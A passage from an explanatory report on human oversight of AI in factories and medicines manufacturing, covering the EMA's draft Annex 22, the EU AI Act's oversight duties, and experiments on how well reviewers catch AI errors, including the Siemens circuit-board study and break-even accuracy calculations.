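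### People in the testing of a model

For the models it permits, the draft requires people to complete several tasks before the plant starts using the AI. For a camera that inspects vials, a process expert would be responsible for defining the acceptance criteria, which the firm must approve before testing starts (clause 4.2). The criteria can differ between types of defect, so the expert could demand a higher detection rate for glass than for fibres. This decision affects every vial the camera inspects, many more than any reviewer on the line will see.

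The criteria must be at least as high as the performance of the process that the model replaces (clause 4.3), so the firm has to know how well the old process worked. It can measure this for vial inspection by giving inspectors a test kit, as LEO Pharma did. But a firm may never have measured how often its specialists chose the right risk rating for deviations, and it would have to do so before it could show that a classifier was no worse.

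Staff who have had access to the test data should not help train the model. A developer who knows that the test kit contains mostly dark particles might tune the model for them without intending to cheat. In a small firm that cannot separate these roles, someone who has had access should help train the model only with a colleague who has not.

Before approving the test results, people must also review which features led to the model's decisions (clause 8.2). This can reveal that the model made a correct rejection for the wrong reason, such as rejecting a cracked item because of a bubble beside the crack. A similar review might have shown that the deviation classifier relied on words such as "sterile".

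Clause 9.2 covers the confidence threshold. If a model's confidence is very low, the firm should consider having it return "undecided" instead of an unreliable answer. The draft doesn't specify who then makes the decision, though a person is the obvious choice.

### Less testing in return for a human check

A firm may put less effort into testing a model that only provides input to an operator's decision. If it does, the description of the model's intended use should include the operator's responsibility, and the firm should monitor the operator's training and consistent performance "like any other manual process" (clause 3.3). The firm should also keep records of the human review. Depending on how critical the process is and how thoroughly the firm has tested the model, a person may have to review or test every output (clause 10.5).

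The less a firm tests an AI tool, the more errors the human reviewer may have to catch. Suppose a firm tests a classifier that rates deviations on 300 past cases and finds no errors. The true error rate is then unlikely to exceed 1%, because a classifier with that rate would have only about a 5% chance of making no errors in the test. If the firm tests it on just 30 cases and finds no errors, the same reasoning rules out only error rates above about 10%. For the next 1,000 deviations, the firm therefore has to allow for roughly 10 wrong ratings after the longer test and 100 after the shorter one. A reviewer would have to catch 90 of those 100 to provide the same protection as the longer test.

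Testing less and relying on a human check can still make sense. A plant may have too few serious deviations on file for a thorough test, and specialists who rate every case themselves can use the classifier as a second opinion while they collect more examples. The human check also gives some protection against errors in cases that the tests did not cover. But the draft does not limit how far a firm may cut testing or set a minimum share of errors that the operator must catch.

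The comparison with other manual processes is most useful for visual inspection, where firms already test people with kits of known defects. Far fewer firms probably have a comparable test for people who approve risk ratings or LLM-written reports. An operator who approves everything is perfectly consistent, so a firm needs to measure whether the operator's decisions are correct as well as consistent.

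### The dispute over excluding generative AI

The EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, which announces a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026, reports that the roughly 1,300 comments on the draft suggested support for allowing technologies such as LLMs in medicines manufacturing. The agency wanted expert advice on a risk-based approach that could replace the blanket exclusion. It was particularly interested in guardrails, technical controls that block or flag unsuitable outputs.

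There is a reasonable case for the exclusion. An LLM may answer the same question differently each time, so a correct answer in a test is weaker evidence that the next answer in production will be correct. Its errors can also be hard for a reviewer to notice. But a model that always gives the same output, though easier to test, can make the same mistake every time. A firm can also measure how often an LLM is wrong by running it repeatedly on known cases.

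A better dividing line seems to be whether a person can check the output independently. An LLM that suggests which old deviations to read does limited harm if an investigator also searches the records in another way. An LLM that judges whether a sterility problem has affected a batch is much riskier, because patients may receive the medicine before anyone discovers a wrong judgement. In one of its questions to the experts, the EMA also singled out areas where deficiencies are hard to detect but have a high impact on patients.

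The EMA also asked them whether there are classes of critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough. It further asked whether controlling the risks might take so much effort that firms should not use generative AI for certain tasks.

The agency's questions treated guardrails and human oversight differently. It asked what validation data, stress tests and failure analyses would justify relying on guardrails, and whether the experts could demonstrate that guardrails work. It also asked what level and form of human oversight firms would still need and whether this would be sufficient, but it did not explicitly request the same kinds of evidence about reviewers. A firm could therefore have to prove that its filter catches fabricated data, but only have to assert that its staff do.

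The EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) scheduled a 35-minute presentation on human oversight and accountability, followed by 20 minutes of questions. Speakers from industry associations led all six topics, but the industry's view may not have dominated, since the EMA also invited academics and regulators and told the speakers to present disagreements among the experts. The listed groups of invitees did not include patients or trade unions, which might have represented the operators who would do the reviewing.

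The annex's drafting group met privately on the second day to review the contributions. The workshop did not change the draft, so the exclusion remained. The EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) of a June meeting gave early 2027 as the publication date, later than the agency had expected. Bhandari, the consultant who described the faulty classifier, was still writing about the annex as a draft in November 2026.

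### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The AI Act sets more detailed duties on human oversight, but only for systems it classifies as high-risk. It divides these duties between the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. For example, a robot manufacturer might be a provider and a kettle factory might be a deployer.

The current text of *Article 14*, on the European Commission's page, requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, override the output, and stop the system safely. The provider must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias.

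An operator who is aware of automation bias may still not resist it. They could read a provider's on-screen warning about it every morning and still accept nearly everything the AI proposes. Article 14 goes further for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where the deployer generally may not act on a match until at least two competent people have confirmed it separately. The article has no such requirement for factory systems.

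Article 26, as given in Bluenote Logic's *Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*, requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These requirements come close to the conditions for a real decision discussed earlier, but the main one missing is independent information. "Support" could include enough time for each case, although this is not explicit in the article.

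The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, but it does not require the workers' consent. The Canadian collective agreement is stricter because it bars the employer from introducing the technology until the union has received the required information.

### Which factory systems count as high-risk

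Two routes to high-risk status matter most in a plant. The first covers AI in certain regulated products, such as machines. A system is high-risk under this route if the product needs an outside assessment before sale and the system is either a safety component of the product or the product itself. The second covers listed uses of AI, including several in managing workers.

In July 2026, the Digital Omnibus narrowed the definition of a safety component. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) excludes systems used solely for aspects of quality control, user assistance, automation or performance optimisation that are unrelated to safety. The exclusion does not apply if a system's failure would endanger health and safety. For example, if a plant relies on a maintenance model to predict when a robot's brakes need replacing, the model's failure could injure someone.

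The table applies these rules to some typical systems. The answers are approximate, because the classification depends on the exact purpose and product.

| AI system | High-risk? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Vision model that stops a robot when a person approaches | Yes, if the machine or component needs an outside assessment | Safety function |
| Camera that looks for dents in kettles | No | Quality control unrelated to safety |
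| Assistant that explains fault codes | Usually not | User assistance |
| LLM that drafts deviation reports | Probably not | Medicines are not among the listed products |
| Software that assigns tasks according to workers' behaviour | Usually yes | Listed use in managing workers |
| Software that evaluates inspectors' performance | Usually yes | Listed use in managing workers |

An error in a deviation report could harm a patient, but that risk would normally fall under GMP rules rather than the AI Act's high-risk duties. How the two sets of rules fit together is not yet fully settled. At the June 2026 meeting that discussed Annex 22, EMA participants and national regulators asked Commission staff to summarise what the Digital Omnibus could mean for medicines regulation.

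The law covers AI systems used to manage workers because they can affect people's careers, livelihoods and rights (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Recital 57*). A system can still be high-risk even if a person makes the final decision. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that the Commission takes this view of recruitment software that meaningfully shapes access to jobs. A ranking, for example, can determine which applicants a manager considers. Under the draft annex on medicines, by contrast, a human final decision can justify less testing of the model.

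Both sets of rules may also apply in the same plant. Using AI to monitor how well operators review vials may help a medicine maker satisfy clause 3.3 of the draft annex, but the monitoring software could be high-risk under the AI Act. Scoring the operators on a test kit with an ordinary spreadsheet would avoid this problem.

For robots, the Omnibus requires the Commission to carry Article 14 of the AI Act over into the Machinery Regulation, so manufacturers will have to make human oversight possible. It does not require the Commission to carry over Article 26, under which the factory would have to assign a competent and properly supported overseer. General workplace safety law still applies to the factory, but it was not written with this role in mind.

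### When the AI Act's duties start

Articles 14 and 26 do not apply to high-risk systems yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms two dates, both of which take account of the Digital Omnibus:

| Systems | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, including the management of workers | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

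The EU postponed the start, originally August 2026 for the listed uses, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

Even after these dates, many older systems will remain outside the rules. If a supplier puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the duties generally apply only after a significant change to its design. European Union lawmakers made clear that this exemption also covers later copies of the same type and model. A factory could therefore buy a copy of an existing worker-monitoring system in 2028 without taking on the Article 26 duties, as long as the design stayed the same.

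Providers and deployers of any AI system, including the kettle camera and the LLM that drafts deviation reports, must already take measures to support the AI literacy of staff who operate or use it. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The duty previously required firms to ensure a sufficient level of literacy, but the Digital Omnibus weakened it, and the new text explicitly does not require them to guarantee any particular level. A short course could therefore count towards compliance even if some participants still could not tell when to reject an output.

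### What the rules leave unmeasured

None of these texts sets a minimum share of AI errors that a reviewer must catch. The draft annex comes closest by requiring firms to monitor operators and keep records. But records of approvals and overrides can look the same for a good reviewer and a poor one.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals | 960 | 960 |
| Overrides | 40 | 40 |
| Wrong ratings corrected | 40 | 10 |
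| Correct ratings changed to wrong ones | 0 | 30 |
| Wrong ratings after review | 10 | 70 |

Reviewer A removes most of the tool's errors, while Reviewer B leaves more errors than the tool made. An inspector who sees only the number of overrides cannot tell which reviewer is which. Someone would first have to establish the correct ratings, and neither the AI Act's articles on oversight nor the rules on batch release requires a firm to do this for its reviewers.

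Data protection guidance has a similar limitation. In *Human review*, the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, expects organisations to log when people override AI decisions and to document sampling methods, target accuracy rates and acceptable tolerances for tests of the AI system. In a medicine plant, these tests could reveal the 50 wrong ratings, but the override log alone would not show how many of them a reviewer corrected.

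Legislators have a fair reason not to set a single number, since some missed defects are far more serious than others. Article 14 requires oversight to be proportionate to the risk. Regulators could still require each firm to choose a target and test whether its reviewers meet it, much as the draft annex requires acceptance criteria for a model.

Guidance may add some of this detail. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, has a guideline on Article 14, and the Digital Omnibus calls for Commission guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26. Inspectors at pharmaceutical plants already have grounds to raise the matter, because a Qualified Person must have continuing assurance that their reliance on the quality system is well founded. The Qualified Person would struggle to demonstrate this for an AI-assisted review if nobody at the firm knew how many errors the reviewers missed.

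## Whether people catch the AI's errors

Researchers who run experiments already know the right answers, so they can measure how many of the AI's errors people catch, which a firm with only an override log cannot do. In some experiments reviewers corrected nearly every AI error, while in others most reviewers made mistakes when the AI misled them.

### Circuit boards at Siemens

The experiment closest to ordinary factory work took place at a Siemens plant in Zug, Switzerland. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, asked workers to approve or reject 200 photographed circuit boards, 28 of which had a defect such as a missing or wrong component. An AI model scored each board from 0 (almost certainly defective) to 100 (almost certainly faultless). Workers knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the model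 could be wrong. The researchers randomly assigned each worker to see either the score alone or the score with a heatmap of suspicious areas. Both groups also had a picture of a faultless board for comparison, according to an earlier version of the paper.

The 56 participants were the whole available workforce of one shift. Six ran out of time, and the researchers excluded two who had approved every board. The other 48 averaged almost 14 years of experience and made 9,600 assessments.

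| Measure | AI alone | Workers with bare score | Workers with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 95.6% | 88.6% | 96.3% |
| Defective boards caught | 92.9% | 82.0% | 93.0% |
| Good boards passed (calculated from the rows above) | 98.3% | 95.2% | 99.6% |
| Wrong AI outputs overruled | – | 86.4% | 96.9% |
| Right AI outputs overruled | – | 6.5% | 1.4% |

The heatmap raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0). Workers took about five seconds per board with or without it. Workers who saw only the score did worse than the AI alone, both at catching defects and at passing good boards. With the heatmap, 73% of workers did better than the AI.

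However, the workers with heatmaps outperformed the AI almost entirely because they judged good boards more accurately. The AI missed two of the 28 defects, and these workers also missed about two on average. They found nearly all the defects that the AI had missed, but approved about as many that it had flagged. A plant could prevent these wrong approvals by letting workers reject boards that the AI passes but not approve boards that it flags. If their judgements had stayed the same, the workers would have missed at most 0.2 defects on average instead of about two. However, the plant would also have scrapped the three good boards that the AI wrongly flagged.

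These workers judged every board, so they could find defects that the AI had missed, which reviewers who see only flagged items cannot do. No group worked without AI, so the experiment cannot show whether the bare score made workers perform worse than they would have unaided.

Senoner and colleagues ran the experiment in June and July 2021, and vision models have improved since. Most of the larger experiments since then come from medicine and online tasks, not from factories. Peh and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of many experiments, in which people with AI did better on average than people alone, but often did worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The Siemens workers who saw only a score fit this pattern, but those who saw heatmaps did not.

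### When a human check improves accuracy

Suppose an AI tool is right in a share *a* of cases. A reviewer corrects a share *c* of its wrong outputs and overturns a share *o* of its right ones. Across all cases, the reviewer then repairs *c*(1 − *a*) and spoils *o* × *a*. Review raises accuracy only if it repairs more than it spoils:

*c*(1 − *a*) > *o* × *a*, which is the same as *a* < *c* / (*c* + *o*).

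The fraction on the right is the break-even accuracy. If the AI is more accurate than this, the reviewer makes the results worse.

Siemens workers who saw only the AI's score corrected 86.4% of its errors (*c*) and overrode 6.5% of its correct answers (*o*), which gives a break-even accuracy of about 93.0%. With the heatmap, *c* was 96.9% and *o* was 1.4%, which raises the break-even accuracy to about 98.6%. The published rates imply that the AI got five of the 200 boards wrong, so its accuracy was 97.5%, between the two break-even values. A worker with only the score corrected about four of the five errors but introduced about 13 new ones, while a worker with the heatmap corrected nearly all five and introduced about three.

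When the AI is usually right, accepting its correct outputs matters more than catching its errors. If workers who saw only the score had caught every AI error but still overturned 6.5% of correct outputs, the break-even accuracy would have risen only from 93.0% to 93.9%. If they had caught the same number of errors as they actually did but overturned only 1.4% of correct outputs, it would have risen to 98.4%. A firm that trains its reviewers only to be suspicious may therefore lower overall accuracy.

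The formula treats all errors as equally serious, which is reasonable for circuit boards that the firm would scrap anyway, but not for glass in an injection. To judge missed defects alone, a plant can compare the number of defects the reviewer finds among items the AI passed with the number the AI flagged but the reviewer approved. The Siemens workers who saw only the AI's score fail both tests, because they missed more defects and rejected more good boards than the AI did.

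### Why the break-even point moves

The calculation assumes that *c* and *o* stay the same as the AI improves, but there are good reasons to expect both rates to change. If they stayed at the heatmap rates and the AI were right 99% of the time, reviewers of 1,000 boards would correct about ten errors and introduce about 14, so the plant should drop the review.

Developers tend to fix obvious errors first, and those that remain may also be hard for people to spot. At Siemens, every worker saw the same five AI errors, so the estimate of *c* depends heavily on how easy those five were to spot. If better models left only errors that reviewers catch half the time, and *o* stayed at 1.4%, the break-even accuracy would fall from 98.6% to 97.3%.

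People may also try less hard when the AI is good. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models this as an incentive problem in which people gain less from checking a better AI, so a very accurate tool can lead to worse joint results than a less accurate one. He tested the idea with 181 professional recruiters, who reviewed 44 CVs. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports that more precise AI assessments reduced effort in Dell'Acqua's study by nearly 40%. In Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky's own online experiment, participants used an AI's probability estimates to help them judge whether statements were true. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the estimate was certain than when it was 50%.

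Review could also become more useful if workers learned from experience that the AI is usually right. If they overturned only 0.5% of its correct outputs and still caught 96.9% of its errors, the break-even accuracy would rise to 99.5%. Their employer's attitude can have the opposite effect. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) hired 450 remote workers in the United States to sort images with AI recommendations and offered the prospect of a longer contract based on an evaluator's feedback. Workers followed the AI less when the evaluator could see how much they relied on it, and their performance fell. An inspector who wants to look independent might similarly overturn more correct outputs.

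The break-even accuracy therefore describes a particular group of reviewers using a particular tool at one time. After a major update to the model, the firm would have to measure both rates again.

### Heatmaps on chest X-rays

Senoner and colleagues repeated the comparison in early 2024 with 113 radiologists in the United States, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed at least one lesion. Heatmaps again raised balanced accuracy, from 79.1% to 83.8%, but radiologists with heatmaps overruled fewer of the AI's wrong outputs than those without them.

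| Reviewers | Wrong outputs overruled (*c*) | Right outputs overruled (*o*) | Break-even accuracy | AI's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens workers, bare score | 86.4% | 6.5% | 93.0% | 97.5% |
| Siemens workers, heatmap | 96.9% | 1.4% | 98.6% | 97.5% |
| Radiologists, bare score | 57.7% | 27.6% | 67.6% | 90% |
| Radiologists, heatmap | 50.8% | 17.9% | 73.9% | 90% |

The radiologists improved with heatmaps because they overruled fewer correct outputs, and this outweighed the errors they no longer corrected. By the formula, the AI would still have been more accurate without the radiologists. But it found only five of the seven images with lesions, while the radiologists in both groups found 90.4%, or more than six. For each additional image with a lesion that they found, they raised about eight additional false alarms with the bare score and about five with the heatmap. A hospital may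 well accept these false alarms, because they lead to another scan, while a missed lesion may be cancer. Human review protects people here even though it lowers overall accuracy.

The most likely reason the two groups differed is that the workers could check the heatmap more easily than the radiologists could. A worker can compare a highlighted corner of a circuit board with the faultless board and see whether a component is missing. When the heatmap highlights a shadow on a lung, the radiologist still has to decide what the shadow is, and the highlighting can make a harmless one look more suspicious. Earlier research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) supports this. AI explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone.

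Explanations in words can have the same weakness. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people relied more on an AI's predictions when an LLM explained them, but were no more accurate on average. With persuasive explanations, fewer people did better than the AI. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* describes experiments in which nurses judged whether patients' cases were emergencies. The nurses handled routine cases well on their own but consistently got them wrong when the AI's prediction was misleading. Adding annotations to the predictions made no significant difference.

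In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, one of the Siemens researchers and two co-authors showed 128 people charts and heatmaps that explained an AI's decisions, with and without a text by GPT-5.6 Sol (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026). The text raised people's sense of understanding by 0.35 points and their trust by 0.26 points on five-point scales. The study did not measure whether they caught more errors. More trust helps when the AI is right but does harm when it is wrong, so a plant should not choose an explanation tool because its reviewers say they like it.

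### Automation bias and its opposite

Researchers distinguish two kinds of error caused by automation bias. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for example by scrapping a good kettle because the camera flagged it. In an error of omission, the person misses a problem that the system did not flag. In a 2010 review summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Parasuraman and Manzey attributed over-reliance to people having limited attention and giving less of it to a task that a machine seems to be handling.

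The clearest evidence that people can miss an AI's errors comes from mammography. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated 19.8% correctly, moderately experienced ones 24.8% and very experienced ones 45.5%.

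Warning people about an AI system, or making them aware of automation bias as the AI Act calls for, may not be enough to stop them from following its wrong advice. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites research on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong AI advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable.

People also often reject good advice. At Siemens, the average worker who saw only the AI's score accepted fewer than one of its five errors but overturned about 13 correct outputs. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the United States Military Academy with the general public in an identification task where participants answered, saw advice and could then change their answer. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*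 (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight.

In the fact-checking experiment, people mainly overrated their own knowledge rather than underrating the AI. Of the statements that participants called definitely false, 29% were true. A firm whose reviewers often override the tool might therefore mistake their overconfidence for distrust. Showing reviewers which of their overrides were wrong would address overconfidence more directly than praising the tool.

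### Attention when errors are rare

Senoner and colleagues acknowledge that defects or lesions were more common in their two experiments, at 14% of images in each, than participants would normally encounter. The difference matters because attention declines during a long search that turns up almost nothing. Inspectors come to expect the next item to be good, look at it more briefly, and need stronger evidence to reject it.

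At five seconds per board, a Siemens worker came across a defect about every 36 seconds, and one that the AI had missed about every eight minutes. If the same AI inspected a line on which one board in 500 was defective, it would miss one defect in about 7,000 boards, so a worker who looked at every board would come across a missed defect roughly once in ten hours. The worker would have to stay alert throughout, with no sign that the effort was worthwhile. The experiment lasted at most 35 minutes, so its correction rate of 96.9% is weak evidence of how well workers would catch the AI's errors over such a shift.

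Factory figures suggest that 35 minutes may already be long. *DualFusionNet*, a paper on automated fabric inspection, cites textile research in which inspectors working by hand, without AI, kept up effective visual focus for only 10 to 30 minutes and missed 25% to 40% of defects. Inspectors who have AI may also look at the product less often. In the Silverline pilot, Ünal and colleagues recorded 82% fewer looks.

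*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work with AI, notes that earlier research disagrees on how time pressure affects automation bias and that the effect may depend on the task. It also cites evidence that people with less confidence in their own ability seek more advice, and that people who trust a machine more than themselves are more likely to go along with it. An inspector who has lost practice since the camera was installed may fit both descriptions.

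### A test with 2,784 reviewers

The largest of these experiments on reviewing AI output used paperwork instead of images. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 people in the United States ten tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Beside each table was a figure for a certain year and type of emissions, supposedly extracted by an AI, and participants had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves to control the errors, which they modelled on real LLM mistakes. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) cite the experiment in discussing automation bias in the *International AI Safety Report*, a government-backed review of research on advanced AI.

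The researchers randomly varied three conditions. Some participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected one, while others only had to reject it. The first three figures were all correct for some participants and all wrong for others. Half of the participants could win a bonus of £0.75 if they were among the most accurate 10%. The researchers then measured performance on the other seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

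Participants who had to enter a correction accepted more of the wrong figures, but they also overturned fewer of the right ones. The extra work therefore lowered both *c* and *o* in the formula. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared in a more detailed analysis. Requiring paperwork for overrides may thus discourage some needless overrides as well as justified ones. Neither the bonus nor the first three figures made a meaningful difference.

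The type of error mattered far more.

| Error in the suggested figure | Share of reviewers who caught it |
|---|---|
| Spelling error, such as two confused digits | 82% |
| Figure from the wrong year or emissions type | About 77% |
| Figure that broke the rules for what counts | 31% |

Reviewers could find the first two types of error by comparing the figure with the table. To find the third, they had to apply definitions from the instructions, which were also printed at the bottom of each screen. Errors in quality documents differ in a similar way. A specialist can check a temperature in a deviation report against the log, but can spot a wrong risk rating only by knowing the rating rules and applying them to the case. A firm that tests its reviewers with mistyped numbers would therefore overestimate how well they catch errors.

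Participants who were sceptical of AI were more accurate, and Beck and colleagues recommend that firms consider such attitudes when choosing reviewers. That advice may not apply in a plant, because more than half of the scored suggestions were wrong, which favoured people who rejected many of them. The sceptics also overturned more of the correct figures, so they might do more harm than good if the AI were right 97% of the time.

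### Experts on familiar tasks

Most participants in studies of automation bias have no stake in the result, so the studies may exaggerate the bias among people doing their own jobs. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, reviewed research on AI that helps people analyse data and make decisions. Nine studies found automation bias and four did not. Most of the nine gave online workers tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend, or gave experts work unlike their own. Three of the nine tested experts on realistic versions of their own tasks and found much weaker evidence of bias. The four that found no bias also tested experts on familiar tasks.

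The Siemens result fits this pattern, but the mammography result does not, since those radiologists were experts doing familiar work. Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. One possible reason is that mammogram ratings are a matter of degree, so a wrong suggestion can seem defensible, whereas a component is either on the board or missing. The Siemens study also repeated its test with online workers, and heatmaps raised their balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, nearly as much as the 7.7 points for factory workers. Expertise seems to protect reviewers most when they can also check the AI's output against clear evidence.

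Experts are prone to dismissing good advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites research in which professional forecasters gave less weight to an algorithm's advice than laypeople did, which reduced their accuracy. A plant that replaces novices with experienced inspectors may therefore miss fewer of the AI's errors but reject more of its good advice.

### Judging first and checking more easily

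Some experimental evidence supports Sterz and colleagues' suggestion to hide the AI's output until the reviewer has formed a view. *Trusting the Tool* lists this among the methods that reduce over-reliance, and Ziadeh and Knoche report that it can also make decisions more accurate. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, where everyone judged first, participants switched to wrong advice at rates of 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other. The experiment had no group that saw the advice immediately, so it does not show how much judging first contributed to these low rates. People who have committed to an answer may also defend it against good advice, which would help explain why rejecting correct advice was the more common error.

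Inspectors who judge each item before seeing the AI's result do the whole task themselves, which removes most of the labour saving in visual inspection. Judging first adds less work when reviewing deviations, because a quality specialist has to read the report anyway and needs only a few more seconds to choose a risk rating before the tool's proposal appears.

The best evidence for making AI output easier to check is still the Siemens heatmap, which raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 points and defects caught by 11 points compared with the score alone. The equivalent for a document would be a link from each statement to the log entry behind it, but this is an inference from the heatmap result, and the experiment did not test it.

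Another approach is to choose which errors the AI makes. In *FlowExtract*, Gil de Avalle, Maruster and colleagues (2026) developed software that converts scanned maintenance flowcharts into searchable data. It connects two steps only where it has found an arrowhead. In tests, 85.5% of the connections it drew were correct, but it found only 54.6% of all connections. They argue that people are better at completing an incomplete chart than at finding a false connection in a plausible one, but they did not test this with reviewers. The argument makes sense for a flowchart, where a box without an arrow is conspicuous. A missing event in a deviation report leaves no visible gap, so the same strategy could make that report more dangerous.

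### Showing how certain the AI is

Reviewers can divide their attention better if they know which outputs are doubtful. The fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues tested several ways of using this information. In the first stage, in July 2024, 1,501 participants judged 30 statements each and always saw the AI's estimate of the chance that the statement was true. The researchers had adjusted these estimates to match how often the AI was right. They used the results to predict how accurate other arrangements would be, then tested five arrangements in a second experiment. The accuracy of each was within 1.6 points of the prediction.

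| Arrangement | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide without AI | 67.3% |
| People decide and see one of three levels of AI certainty | 73.2% |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| People decide and see the AI's exact estimate | 73.5% |
| AI decides when it is confident, people decide the rest unaided | 74.8% |
| AI decides when it is confident, people decide the rest with its estimate | 75.1% |

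In the second experiment, showing people the estimate improved their accuracy by about four points compared with no AI, less than the six points predicted. No group saw a plain "true" or "false" from the AI, so the experiment does not separate the benefit of showing uncertainty from the benefit of having AI advice. A simple display with three levels worked almost as well as an exact percentage.

People were more accurate than the AI only when it estimated the chance that a statement was true at between about 33% and 69%. When the AI was more certain, they would have done better to follow it every time. This explains why the arrangements that left confident cases to the AI did best. But under those arrangements nobody sees the AI's confident mistakes, so a plant would have to decide whether slightly higher average accuracy is worth that risk.

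An AI tool can also express uncertainty by declining to answer, as the draft annex on medicines suggests for cases of very low confidence. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* raises the possibility that people who consider themselves experts would then be more willing to accept the answers the AI does give, while people less confident in their expertise would be less willing. If so, having the tool decline to answer could help experienced inspectors but hinder new ones.

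The fact-checking experiment used GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024. Agarwal and colleagues also estimated the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. With the newer model, the best arrangement would still send some statements to people, but far fewer than with GPT-4o, and it would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. The estimate assumes that people would respond to a given level of certainty from the new model exactly as they did with the old one.

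## Accountability and how a firm can test its human check

A firm may keep a human review even when it adds little accuracy, so that somebody is accountable for the result. Whether this is fair depends on what the reviewer could realistically have noticed, which the firm can measure.

### From approval to responsibility

The usual argument for a human final decision has four steps:

1. A named person approves each important output.
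2. That person could have refused.
3. Therefore, that person answers for the result.
4. Therefore, the firm has an incentive to prevent errors.

One objection is that a specialist who signs a long AI-written document after five minutes has approved it without reviewing it. A commentary in BioCentury argues that nobody can review 90 pages of fluent text at the speed an AI produces them. Defenders can reply that a signature never meant that the signer had checked everything personally, since a Qualified Person also relies on other people's work. This is a good reply if the firm states what each signature covers. For example, a signature might mean only that the specialist compared every temperature in the report with the log.

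A reviewer may also have the formal power to refuse without a real chance to use it, because that takes independent information, competence, time and authority. Ji adds that a person can remain responsible for the final decision while the AI system shifts their attention and confidence. But some reviewers clearly can refuse, since the Siemens workers who saw heatmaps overruled 97% of the AI's wrong outputs. The claim that the reviewer could have refused is therefore true only in some workplaces, and a firm has to find out whether it is true in its own.

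Even a reviewer who could have refused is rarely the only person who could have prevented the error. An engineer chose the threshold, and a manager decided how many items the reviewer gets per hour. Defenders of holding the reviewer responsible can reply that other people's mistakes don't remove the reviewer's share of responsibility. Part of this dispute arises because "answer for" can mean either explaining a decision or taking the blame for its outcome. A firm can reasonably ask any reviewer for an explanation, but blaming the reviewer is fair only if they had a realistic chance of noticing the problem.

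Finally, naming a reviewer could weaken the firm's incentive to prevent errors, because replacing a reviewer may be cheaper than repairing the tool. But regulators and injured customers usually pursue the firm. Hubmayr, in *What You’re Not Told by AI—and the Consequences*, concludes from the Purolea warning letter that a firm cannot delegate its accountability to AI. That is right, but the firm's incentive then comes from its own liability and would exist without a named reviewer.

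### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares this to accidents in which the nearest human operator is blamed despite having had little control. Blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation and harms the operator, whether or not anyone intended it.

One of Elish's original cases is an industrial accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. On 28 March 1979, maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off a flow of cooling water. The reactor shut down automatically, but a relief valve jammed open and more water drained away. Backup pipes could not replace it because somebody had left valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators also had no direct reading of a crucial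 water level and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Believing there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted.

Two weeks later, a newspaper blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. A presidential commission found problems throughout the system, but still wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". The operators did make the accident worse, but managers had kept the reactor running for weeks despite trouble with the clogged pipe, and designers had decided what the control room would display. The focus on the operators drew attention away from the managers and designers.

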